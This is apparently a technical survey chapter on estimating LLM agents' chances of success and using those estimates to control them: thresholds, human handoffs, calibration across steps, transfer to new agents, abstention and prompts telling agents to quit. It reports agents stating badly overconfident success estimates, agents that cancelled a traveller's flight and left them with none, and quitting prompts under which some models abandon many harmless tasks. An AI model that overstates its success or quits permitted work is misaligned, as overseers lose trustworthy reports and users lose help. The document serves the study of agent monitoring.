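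In Chow's setting the classifier decides once, whereas an agent's controller can decide again at the next step. Suppose the estimate at step 5 is 0.80, and the agent is about to ask the customer which tablet they mean. There is a 75% chance that the answer settles the question and raises the estimate to 0.98. Otherwise the estimate falls to 0.26. Handing over immediately costs $5. Waiting for the answer costs 0.75 × $1 + 0.25 × $5 = $2 on average, because the controller can still hand over if the answer is unhelpful. Lin and colleagues describe this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting may bring useful evidence but risks an irreversible action. The refund agent's controller should therefore apply the threshold just before a call to the return or payment tool. Applying it to every harmless lookup would bring in the employee too early.

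### A limit on failures in 1,000 runs

A shop may prefer to cap the failure rate instead of putting a price on each failure. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 runs, of which 800 would succeed, and the shop wants at most 5% of the runs it lets through to fail. A simple rule is to let through only runs with an estimated chance of success of at least 0.95 and give the rest to an employee.

Three estimators lead to very different results under this rule. The first gives every run an estimate of 0.80. The second gives 600 runs 0.96 and the other 400 runs 0.56, which match the actual success rates. The third sorts the runs into the same two groups but gives them 0.99 and 0.97. The last column shows the cost at $50 per failure and $5 per run sent to the employee.

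| Estimates | ECE | AUROC | Runs let through | Failures among them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | $5,000 |
| 0.96 and 0.56 | 0 | 0.80 | 600 | 24 | $3,200 |
| 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1,000 | 200 | $10,000 |

The constant estimator is perfectly calibrated, but the controller can't let any run through, so an employee handles every case and the shop still pays for the agent. With the second estimator, the controller lets 600 runs through and about 24 of them fail, a selective risk of 4%. With the third, it lets every run through and 20% fail, which is four times the limit and the same failure rate as with no controller.

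The third estimator is easy to repair. With enough labelled runs, a developer can correct its estimates, from 0.99 to 0.96 and from 0.97 to 0.56, or keep them and raise the threshold to 0.98. Either change gives the results in the second row. Calibration is therefore essential when someone fixes the threshold in advance, from costs or from a limit on failures. A threshold tuned on labelled runs from the same agent can make up for poor calibration, and the conformal methods described later choose thresholds this way. Changing the threshold would not help the constant estimator, because the controller can only let through all the runs or none.

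A budget for the total number of failures also needs calibration. The controller can track it by adding up the failure risks of the runs it lets through. For the second estimator, the sum over the 600 accepted runs is 600 × 0.04 = 24, which is correct. For the third, the sum over all 1,000 runs is 600 × 0.01 + 400 × 0.03 = 18, so the shop would believe it was well within a budget of 30 when the actual number of failures is 200.

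### Decisions that use only the ranking

Now suppose an employee has time to review 100 of the 1,000 runs before they take effect, and the controller picks the 100 with the lowest estimates. With either the second or third estimator, it picks 100 runs from the weaker group of 400, and about 44 of those would have failed. The constant estimator gives every run the same estimate, so the controller can only pick at random, and its selection would contain about 20 failures. The third estimator's ECE of 0.18 makes no difference here, because the controller only compares runs with each other.

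The same is true when an agent drafts several possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that no strictly increasing correction of the scores can change which candidate wins, except through how ties are broken. Ties made up 67% of comparisons in the scores it studied, but breaking them at random doesn't systematically improve the choice.

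Ranking is enough only if the scores mean the same thing across the runs being compared. Suppose one employee reviews both refunds and exchanges, and the estimator is accurate for refunds but overconfident for exchanges. It may rank the runs correctly within each type and still send the employee a refund with a 70% chance of success before an exchange with a 50% chance. Choosing the riskiest runs also makes sense only if review helps most where the risk is highest, which isn't always true.

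Comparing an estimate with a number fixed in advance requires calibration, while choosing among runs requires only a good ranking. An estimator with no discrimination is useful only for deciding whether the agent as a whole is good enough to run. Developers should also check the measure that fits the decision. Raghu and colleagues found on four benchmarks, including τ²-bench and WebShop, that recalibration could change their score substantially while leaving ranking measures nearly unchanged. A high AUROC therefore gives a shop little reason to trust a fixed threshold of 0.90.

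### Why recalibration cannot create discrimination

Recalibration applies a function to the estimate and uses no other information about the run. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show what this can and can't achieve by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q)

S is the estimate, C is the actual success rate among runs that receive that estimate, and Q is the probability of success given everything in the prefix. The first part is miscalibration. The second is information loss, which arises when the estimator gives the same value to runs with different chances of success. The third is uncertainty that remains even if the estimator uses the prefix perfectly.

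If the prefixes of the 1,000 runs contain no information beyond the two groups, the parts are as follows.

| Estimates | Miscalibration | Information loss | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for all | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.1216 | 0.1600 |
| 0.96 and 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.1216 | 0.1216 |
| 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.0678 | 0 | 0.1216 | 0.1894 |

Recalibration can turn the third estimator into the second by removing the 0.0678, but the 0.0384 remains because two runs with the same estimate before the correction still have the same estimate after it.

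Most recalibration methods use an increasing function, so a higher score stays higher. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that any split of the runs made by a threshold on the corrected scores can also be made by a different threshold on the original scores. The AUROC is also unchanged, except for the effect of ties. A decreasing function would reverse the ranking and turn an AUROC of 0.23 into 0.77. This can make a consistently backwards score useful, but the information must already be in the score.

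Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, express the same limit in terms of coverage. They define ranking error as the accuracy of the best possible selection of a given size minus the accuracy of the actual selection. In the example, the best selection at 60% coverage is the stronger group, which has a success rate of 0.96. The constant estimator can only select 600 runs at random, which gives a success rate of 0.80, so its ranking error is 0.16 however well it is calibrated. In their experiments on image and text classifiers, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. Only calibrators that used additional features of each input improved ranking meaningfully.

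A developer who wants better discrimination therefore has to give the calibrator more information. The type of request might be enough. If exchanges with an estimate of 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, while refunds with an estimate of 0.8 succeed 80% of the time, calibrating the two types separately ranks those refunds above those exchanges. Holistic Trajectory Calibration gives its calibrator much more information, using 48 features.

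### When equal risk calls for different actions

So far the employee has always been able to put things right. More realistically, the run succeeds with some probability s after the employee takes over, and s depends on the prefix. The intervention advantage of a handoff is then

advantage = L(s − p) − c

The controller should intervene if this is positive. When s = 1, this is Chow's rule. When s is below 1 but the same for every run, a threshold on p is still the best policy, but the threshold drops to s − c/L. For an employee who succeeds 98% of the time, the threshold is 0.88 instead of 0.90. If s varies between runs with the same p, no threshold on p can always give the right decision.

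Runs A and B, the earlier refund runs, each had an 18% chance of success, but a handoff could rescue only run A, which had not yet filed its return.

Past a certain point, the advantage can even fall as the risk rises, as in these three cases, where a failure still costs $50 and the employee $5:

| Situation | Success if the agent continues | Success if an employee takes over | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
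| Simple refund, not yet filed | 0.95 | 0.99 | −$3 |
| Unclear request, not yet filed | 0.60 | 0.98 | +$14 |
| Return filed, probably for the wrong item | 0.10 | 0.10 | −$5 |

If the employee has time for only one of these runs, picking the riskiest is the worst choice. Lin and colleagues point out that thresholds on risk are optimal only if the advantage rises with the risk. Methods for learning to defer, which the section on routing covers, address a related problem by including the expert's error rate in the decision.

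### What training on intervention outcomes gains

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Calibration Is Not Control* that developers should train monitors to predict the results of intervening as well as the risk of failure. Ordinary records lack the data for this because they show only what happened after the action that was taken. In ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed a recorded run up to a chosen point and tried each option from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to the simulator's planning program, or stopping. They scored a success as 1, a failure as −1 and stopping as 0, and subtracted 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step.

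One study measured controllers by their regret, the gap between the best result available at a prefix and the result of the action chosen. Thresholds on a failure score gave a regret of 0.506, even though the score's AUROC of 0.74 and ECE of 0.06 look respectable. A controller that used 26 features of the prefix and learned from the outcomes of all three options had a regret of 0.110.

Those two controllers differ in several ways, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison in which they kept the features, the prediction model and the two-threshold rule the same and changed only what the model was trained to predict. Regret was 0.513 when it predicted failure and 0.094 when it predicted the utility of a handoff. Predicting the advantage gave a slightly worse 0.152, because the difference between two options doesn't show when both are worse than stopping. A controller that predicted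 both utilities separately had the lowest regret, 0.069.

The failure score did poorly because it gave recoverable and hopeless runs similar scores. Among prefixes scoring above 0.7, a handoff was the best action for 46% and stopping was best for 48%. Recalibration did not fix this. When Zhang and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a standard increasing correction, to the agent's stated confidence, its ECE fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 even after they chose new thresholds.

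The gain was smaller but still clear in live use. On 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, the controller based on failure risk handed over 48% of runs and had a success rate of 37%. The controller trained on intervention outcomes handed over 35% and had a success rate of 45%. Handing over every run gave a success rate of 40%.

The new controller still achieved very little utility, averaging 0.020 per run, compared with −0.146 for the failure-based controller and −0.010 for stopping every run after one step. Stopping immediately was a strong alternative because the agent alone succeeded only 24% of the time and a failure subtracted as much utility as a success added. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of better handoffs from that of better decisions to stop.

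### The case for a simple threshold

For many systems, a threshold on the success estimate may still be the better choice. If the intervention almost always works, the controller needs only the failure risk. Zhang and colleagues show this with a hypothetical check that always supplies the right answer. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −0.5, and using the check subtracts 0.1. With failure risk r, continuing is worth 1 − 1.5r and checking is worth 0.9, so the controller should check whenever r exceeds 1/15. A competent employee who reviews the case before the agent files anything comes close to such a check.

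At the other extreme, no controller can gain much when the intervention is weak. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HotpotQA, the intervention was to have the same model redo its answer. The more elaborate controller reduced regret only from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, and the HotpotQA difference could easily be due to chance.

Predictions about an intervention also depend on its details. When the planning program in ALFWorld took only two steps before the run ended, the failure score had a regret of 0.232, while the three single scores trained on handoff outcomes had regrets between 0.304 and 0.358. Separately predicting the utility of continuing and the utility of handing over still did better, with a regret of 0.106, though this test was small. A success estimate, by contrast, describes the agent working alone, so it remains valid when the shop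 hires a new employee or switches backup models.

Data may be the biggest practical obstacle. Every finished run with a known outcome can help train a success estimator, but comparing actions from the same prefix requires an environment that can be replayed, and a shop can't replay an interaction with a real customer. In ALFWorld, collecting both the continuation and the handoff took about twice as long as collecting the continuation alone. In a separate test, a well-chosen quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the gain.

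A developer can also supply some of the missing information by hand. For the refund agent, applying a threshold before the return is filed and forbidding handoffs afterwards gives the right decision in both run A and run B. Better thresholds can help even without extra information. When Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the order of the actions with hindsight, regret on the failure score fell from 0.506 to 0.275. This closed more than half the gap to the controller trained on intervention outcomes, although a real controller could not use hindsight to choose its thresholds.

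These arguments are strongest for a reliable reviewer who steps in before anything irreversible happens, and weaker for handoffs in the middle of a run. In a second ALFWorld test, with prefixes spread across each run, thresholds on failure risk had a regret of 0.286, while handing over at every prefix had 0.263, so using the monitor was no better than ignoring it. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that interventions consistently harmed the performance of agents that already had high success rates.

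A shop can test its threshold without replaying runs. In a small share of runs, it can decide at random whether to hand over, then compare results with and without a handoff at each level of estimated risk. If the average benefit of a handoff rises with the risk, a threshold is the best policy that the estimate alone can support. The controller needs a way to identify which of the riskiest runs can still be saved if the benefit drops among them.

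## How accurate the estimates are during a run and on unfamiliar agents

An estimator can be accurate on average over a run but badly wrong at the step where the controller uses it, such as just before the refund agent files a return.

### Scoring an estimate at every step

A checkpoint is a point in a run at which the estimator outputs a value. The simplest way to score the estimates is to pool the checkpoints of all runs and calculate a single ECE, which Lin and colleagues call the trajectory-checkpoint ECE.

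Errors at different steps can cancel out when checkpoints from those steps are pooled. Suppose 100 refund runs are under way at step 5, and 70 of them will succeed. By step 15, half of the runs have finished, all successfully, and only 20 of the 50 still going will succeed. An estimator that outputs 0.6 for every run at both steps is 0.10 too low at step 5 and 0.20 too high at step 15. But 90 of the 150 pooled checkpoints, or 60%, belong to successful runs, so the pooled error is zero.

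The signed gap avoids this problem. It is the average estimate at a given step minus the success rate of the runs that reach that step, so a positive value means overconfidence. In the example it is −0.10 at step 5 and +0.20 at step 15. An analyst could instead calculate ECE separately at each step, but ECE tends to be too high when few runs remain, and the largest of several such values is even more inflated. When Lin and colleagues simulated an estimator that was perfectly calibrated at every step, the ECE at its worst step was typically 2.2 times its pooled ECE.

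The margin of error must also account for the fact that checkpoints from the same run share its outcome and so are not independent observations. Lin and colleagues therefore resample whole runs, recalculate the score each time and see how much it varies. They also refit any calibrator in every repetition, which roughly doubled the margins for the fitted estimators in one experiment. The controller should be switched off during such a test, because otherwise it ends the runs that look hopeless before anyone can see how they would have turned out.

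### Overconfidence late in a run

Lin and colleagues applied these measures to 300 HotpotQA questions. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B had at most six steps, and at each step it could search for articles or give its answer. At every step it also stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. The last column shows the signed gap after applying a single increasing correction fitted to the pooled checkpoints.

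| Step | Stated confidence | Success rate | Runs reaching the step | Signed gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 65.7% | 300 | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 63.4% | 65.9% | 299 | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 84.2% | 68.0% | 256 | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 62.4% | 34.5% | 55 | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 55.9% | 27.6% | 29 | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 45.3% | 13.3% | 15 | +0.320 | +0.414 |

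Most runs ended at step 3, and most of those that continued failed. The agent's confidence fell between steps 3 and 4, but the success rate fell further. The agent seems to lower its confidence too little when it is still searching.

The correction lowered the pooled ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed the errors from step 4 onwards. A calibrator that also takes the step number as an input could correct them if there were enough long runs to fit it, but here only 15 runs reached step 6.

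Lin and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions and with two small models in ALFWorld, where runs could last up to 50 steps. On HotpotQA, "early" means steps 1–2 and "late" means steps 4–6. In ALFWorld, "early" means steps 1–10 and "late" means steps 41–50.

| Agent | Task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 0.657 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
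| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 0.717 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 0.514 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 0.317 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

Overconfidence grew in all four cases. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated, with a pooled ECE of 0.248 against 0.125. Gemini's late gap is imprecise because it comes from only 13 checkpoints, but the increase is fairly secure (95% interval 0.084 to 0.597). The early gap was positive for two models and negative for the other two, so a correction fitted to one agent could worsen another's calibration.

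Confidence in single steps can err in the opposite direction from confidence in the whole run. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B grew more underconfident about its individual steps while becoming overconfident about the run. A developer who uses both signals has to check the calibration of each.

### Stated confidence against a step counter

Since long runs tend to fail, a controller could ignore what the agent says and just count steps. Lin and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression whose only real input was the step number. These are the results in ALFWorld, over all checkpoints:

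| Agent | Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Stated confidence | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Stated, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Step counter | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stated confidence | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stated, recalibrated | <0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Step counter | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

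The step counter did better than stated confidence on every measure for both agents. It works well in ALFWorld because the tasks vary widely in difficulty. Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest type it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time.

Llama's stated confidence ranked runs worse than chance, so a controller that relied on it would do worse than one that ignored it. Recalibration made the score almost perfectly calibrated but useless for telling successful runs from failed ones, because the correction had to be an increasing function. When higher confidence goes with less success, the best increasing function is close to a constant, in this case about 0.11, the share of checkpoints that came from successful runs. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of only 0.707, still below the step counter's.

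However, the step counter gives every run at step 20 the same estimate, so its AUROC among those runs is 0.5. A controller can use it to decide when to give up on runs in general, but not to choose between two runs at the same step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* recommends comparing runs at the same step, preferably attempts at the same task, to remove the step counter's advantage.

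The baseline must also use only information available during the run. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the runs that took exactly three steps and in 13% of those that reached step 6. Adding the run's final length to the step counter raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but a live controller can't use that length because it isn't known until the run ends.

On HotpotQA, the step counter did less well against stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-32B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.591 and the counter had 0.562, a difference too small to be reliable. Gemini's runs were so short and uniform that the counter ranked them no better than chance, and stated confidence was clearly better. Whether an agent's confidence adds anything to the step number therefore has to be tested on each task.

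### A single score for all the estimates in a run

ECE alone would favour Llama's recalibrated confidence over the step counter, and AUROC alone would miss probabilities that are all far too high. The weighted score for whole runs that Raghu and colleagues propose, the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS), is sensitive to both problems at every step:

TPS = w₁S(F₁, Y) + w₂S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y)

F_t is the estimate at step t, Y is the final outcome, and the weights w are positive and fixed in advance. S is any score, such as the Brier score, that is best on average when the estimate equals the true probability.

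Calculating one Brier score from the average of a run's estimates can reward exaggeration. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 at step 1 and then moves to either 0.8 or 0.2 at step 2. In the good case, the true probabilities average 0.65. An estimator that outputs 1 instead of 0.8 at step 2 has an average of 0.75, which is closer to the true 0.8. If it also outputs 0 instead of 0.2 in the bad case, its expected Brier score is 0.1625, better than the 0.1825 it would get by reporting the true probabilities. Scoring only the last estimate avoids this problem but ignores the earlier ones.

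Raghu and colleagues tested their score on 201 τ²-bench runs by Gemma 4 31B, whose stated confidences clustered near 0.90, 0.95 and 1. For S they used the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Recalibration raised the TPS by 5.67 and lowered the AUROC by only 0.010. The recalibrated confidence was only 0.008 better than a constant estimate equal to the overall success rate. Almost all of the improvement came from removing extreme overconfidence. The log score magnifies such errors because it has no lower limit and heavily penalizes near-certain predictions that turn out wrong. With the Brier score, the change could not have exceeded 1.

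Runs that hit the step limit are also hard to score, because their outcome may be unknown. In WebShop, this happened in 145 of the 308 runs that Raghu and colleagues analysed. Those runs lasted 30 steps on average, compared with about 10 for the rest, yet the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. Leaving them out would mean testing the estimator mostly on easier tasks. The exact method is to weight the two possible outcomes by the chance that the run would have succeeded if it had continued. If nobody has estimated that chance, Raghu and colleagues count the run as a failure, which is correct for a shop with a firm limit of 50 steps.

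### Frontier models

Models can be overconfident before they take any action. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its chances by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chances by 38 and 41 points.

More capable models can give equally poor estimates. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files of an existing program. A separate copy of each model, which could read the code but not change it, then estimated the chance of success. Before seeing any of the work, the copy of Gemini 3 Pro estimated 99% on average, while the model's actual success rate was 22%. The table shows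 the later estimates, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run and for the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Estimates during the run | AUROC during the run | Estimate at the end | AUROC at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 | 61% | 0.55 |

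Confidence fell during the run for all three models, but it fell about equally in successful and failed runs. Claude's estimates went from 31 points too high to 10 points too low, but they didn't get any better at separating successes from failures. The sample is small, with only 22 to 35 successes per model. The 95% interval for the AUROC of Claude's final estimates runs from 0.42 to 0.67, so the differences between AUROCs in the table may be noise.

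These falling estimates seem to contradict the growing overconfidence that Lin and colleagues found. Part of the explanation is that the two studies define "late" differently. Kaddour and colleagues use a fraction of each run's final length, so the same runs appear at every checkpoint. When checkpoints are step numbers instead, the runs that remain at the end are mostly hard ones. This can't explain the whole difference, because Lin and colleagues also found overconfidence in the last quarter of HotpotQA runs when they used fractions. The studies also differ in their tasks and in who makes the estimate, and a separate copy of the model may judge a run differently from the agent doing the work.

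Kaddour and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by telling the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, while the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, and ordinary recalibration worked much better, reducing ECE to 0.01. For Claude, the estimates fell more for bad code and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though this increase could be due to chance.

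Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked each agent for its confidence after the run. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved from a low level on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and got worse in some of the newest models. Agents on τ-bench were still severely overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had confidence scores that were of some use for selecting successful runs.

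Faulty tests can exaggerate overconfidence. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently solves the task is marked as failing and looks overconfident. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and calibration improved markedly when Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

On long web searches, stated confidence can work well, but only at the very end. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models of widely varying size on difficult research questions, with up to 80 tool calls. Stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, none of the signals tested, including token probabilities, averaged above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

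Li and colleagues attribute this to agents switching from one line of search to another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence before the last switch barely correlated with the outcome (below 0.15), but five steps after it the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. This makes sense, because low confidence in a line of search is a poor guide to the final answer if the agent then drops that line.

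The final AUROC of 0.85 is far above the 0.51–0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code. One likely reason is that a research agent can compare its answer with all the clues in the question, while a program can look right and still fail tests that the reviewer can't see.

Developers with access to a model's internal activations may get more accurate estimates. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* compared activation-based estimators against recalibrated token probabilities and Holistic Trajectory Calibration. An activation-based method had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations of model and environment. However, these estimators also scored finished runs, and providers of closed models don't give customers access to activations.

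### Moving an estimator to a new agent

A team that switches to a new model has no past runs of it, so it may want to keep an estimator trained on other agents. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests how well this works on 4,989 runs by ten agents on 500 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One classifier estimates the probability of success and another the probability of failure, both from the agent's actions and the feedback so far. The system predicts an outcome as soon as either probability reaches 0.95. Cao trained the classifiers on nine agents, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this with each agent held out in turn.

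The success predictions transferred well on average, with a mean confidence of 96.6% and an accuracy of 94.6%. The failure predictions transferred less well, with a confidence of 96.1% and an accuracy of 85.4%. More than half of this gap between confidence and accuracy came from differences in how often the agents succeed. When Cao adjusted the probabilities to the new agent's success rate, the gap fell from 10.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This adjustment requires first measuring the new agent's success rate.

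The averages don't show a large error for GPT-5 mini. The system predicted success in 235 of GPT-5 mini's runs with about 97% confidence, but only 78% of those predictions were right. After adjusting for the success rate, a gap of 0.142 remained. Failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of 0.105 after the same adjustment.

To test whether agents generally differ this much, Cao took each of the 45 pairs of agents, trained a predictor on the other eight agents, and applied it to both members of the pair. The median difference between the two agents' gaps was 0.018 for success predictions and 0.039 for failure predictions, both below the 0.05 that Cao had set in advance as a sign of broad variation. But the errors for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 persisted whichever agent they were paired with. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 increased GPT-5 mini's gap from 0.113 to 0.170.

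Cao then trained and tested the same kind of predictor on 29 models in TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and the pattern did not reappear. There was nothing to measure for GPT-5 mini because the predictor did not predict success for any of its runs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the predictor made 45 failure predictions with a gap of 0.062, but the 95% interval included zero (−0.109 to 0.256). The original errors may therefore depend on the combination of agent and task, and a good result with one agent is weak evidence that the predictor will work on another.

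A fairly small number of labelled runs from the new agent can correct the level of the estimates. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, recalibrating with 25 labelled runs lowered the ECE in about three-quarters of their resamples, and recalibrating with 200 lowered it in almost all of them. More labels did not improve discrimination.

A small trial is also enough to detect an error as large as GPT-5 mini's. Of 50 runs predicted to succeed with 97% confidence, one or two should fail if that confidence is accurate, but about 11 would fail if only 78% of the predictions were right. The shop has to let those runs finish, because it can't check the prediction for a run that the controller stops early.

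## Abstaining from an answer or an action

When the success estimate is too low, a controller's simplest option is to abstain. It can withhold the result of a finished run or block the agent's next action.

Withholding a result works if nothing takes effect until the controller releases it, as with a program, a research answer or a draft email. The refund agent changes the shop's records as it works, so its controller has to decline actions instead.

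| | Withholding a result | Declining an action |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The finished run, including its result | The prefix and the proposed action |
| Threshold | One value, from Chow's rule | Stricter for actions that do more harm or are harder to undo |
| Output | The result, or a message that there is none | The action, or an explanation of why the agent won't take it |
| Cost | The value of any correct results withheld, plus the computing already spent | The lost chance of success, plus any half-finished work |

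Abstaining partway through a task can be as bad as failing it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. They cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat and reported that the rebooking had failed, which left the traveller with no flight. To prevent this, a controller would have had to decline the cancellation, even though that step was almost certain to work.

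### A risk-coverage curve from ten runs

A risk-coverage curve shows how the failure rate changes as the controller releases more runs. It is built by sorting finished runs by score and releasing them one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring run. In an example with ten runs, six succeeded.

| Score of the run added | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Success | 10% | 0% |
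| 0.94 | Success | 20% | 0% |
| 0.91 | Failure | 30% | 33% |
| 0.88 | Success | 40% | 25% |
| 0.82 | Success | 50% | 20% |
| 0.75 | Success | 60% | 17% |
| 0.66 | Failure | 70% | 29% |
| 0.58 | Success | 80% | 25% |
| 0.41 | Failure | 90% | 33% |
| 0.30 | Failure | 100% | 40% |

The average of the ten risks, 0.22, approximates the area under the curve. An uninformative score would average 0.40, and a perfect ranking would average 0.11. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports this area along with the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, which would be 25% and 33% here. Real curves need far more data than this example. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting any risk computed from fewer than 50 accepted cases.

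The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures ranking, not calibration. It also covers only scores from finished runs, which may rank runs much better than scores taken earlier in a run, as Li and colleagues found on long web searches.

The curve also leaves out what happens to the runs that the controller doesn't release. Suppose it releases the top six, a failure costs $50, and each withheld result costs $5. The total is $50 + 4 × $5 = $70, compared with $200 for releasing all ten. Suppose instead that the runs are exchanges, and the controller abstains after the agent has cancelled the original order but before it has placed the new one. If each interrupted exchange costs $40 to sort out, the total is $210, which is $10 more than the shop would have lost with no controller. Coverage is 60% and selective risk is 17% in both examples.

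A developer can draw a similar curve for single actions, counting harm instead of failures. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ranks actions by a calibrated failure probability multiplied by a score for how bad the consequences would be. In its simulation, this ranking gave 49% less harm, averaged over coverage levels, than ranking by failure probability alone, but only 10% less than ranking by consequences alone. Using raw scores instead of calibrated probabilities raised the share of runs with a seriously harmful action from 7.0% to 8.2% in the full system, which sends risky actions to a check, a sandbox or a human. The simulation never used the option to abstain, and it assumed how well the other interventions work, so it provides evidence about which actions deserve scrutiny but not about the effect of abstaining.

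### Discarding weak attempts

If an agent can attempt a task several times before anything takes effect, the controller can discard the attempts that look weakest. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin (2026) do this in *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*. They split the agent's written reasoning into chunks and score each chunk by how abstract it is, from broad plans to fine details. A classifier then predicts failure from how the scores rise and fall over the run. One way to get the scores, described in their *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, is to fit a ranking to a language model's pairwise comparisons of the chunks.

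The classifier predicted the failures of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with an AUROC of 0.89. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted olympiad-level science questions five times each. Discarding low-scoring attempts raised the success rate from 58.2% to 68.0%, which closed 39.5% of the gap to the roughly 83% that a perfect selector would have reached. At every level of coverage, the method beat a baseline that used only length. It did not work on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond or on the reasoning of Qwen3-30B.

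Both results depend only on how attempts rank by confidence, so they support discarding the lowest-ranked attempts but not using a fixed threshold such as 0.9. They also come from different tasks, so the AUROC of 0.89 doesn't explain the size of the gain on the science questions.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) gives a possible reason why length is a weak signal for coding agents. Features describing the structure of SWE-agent's runs had an AUROC of 0.790, and length alone had 0.659. About 44% of the failed runs were stuck in long editing loops, and the other 56% ended early with a faulty solution. The stuck runs were more than three times as long on average, so a controller that flagged only long runs would miss most of the failures.

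### Telling the agent to quit

A developer can also skip the estimate and tell the agent when to quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the tools' responses. In each scenario, the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. Under the strictest prompt, the agent had to quit if, for example, it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

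Safety rose by 0.40 on average, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. A milder prompt, which just mentioned that the agent could quit, raised safety by 0.17. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
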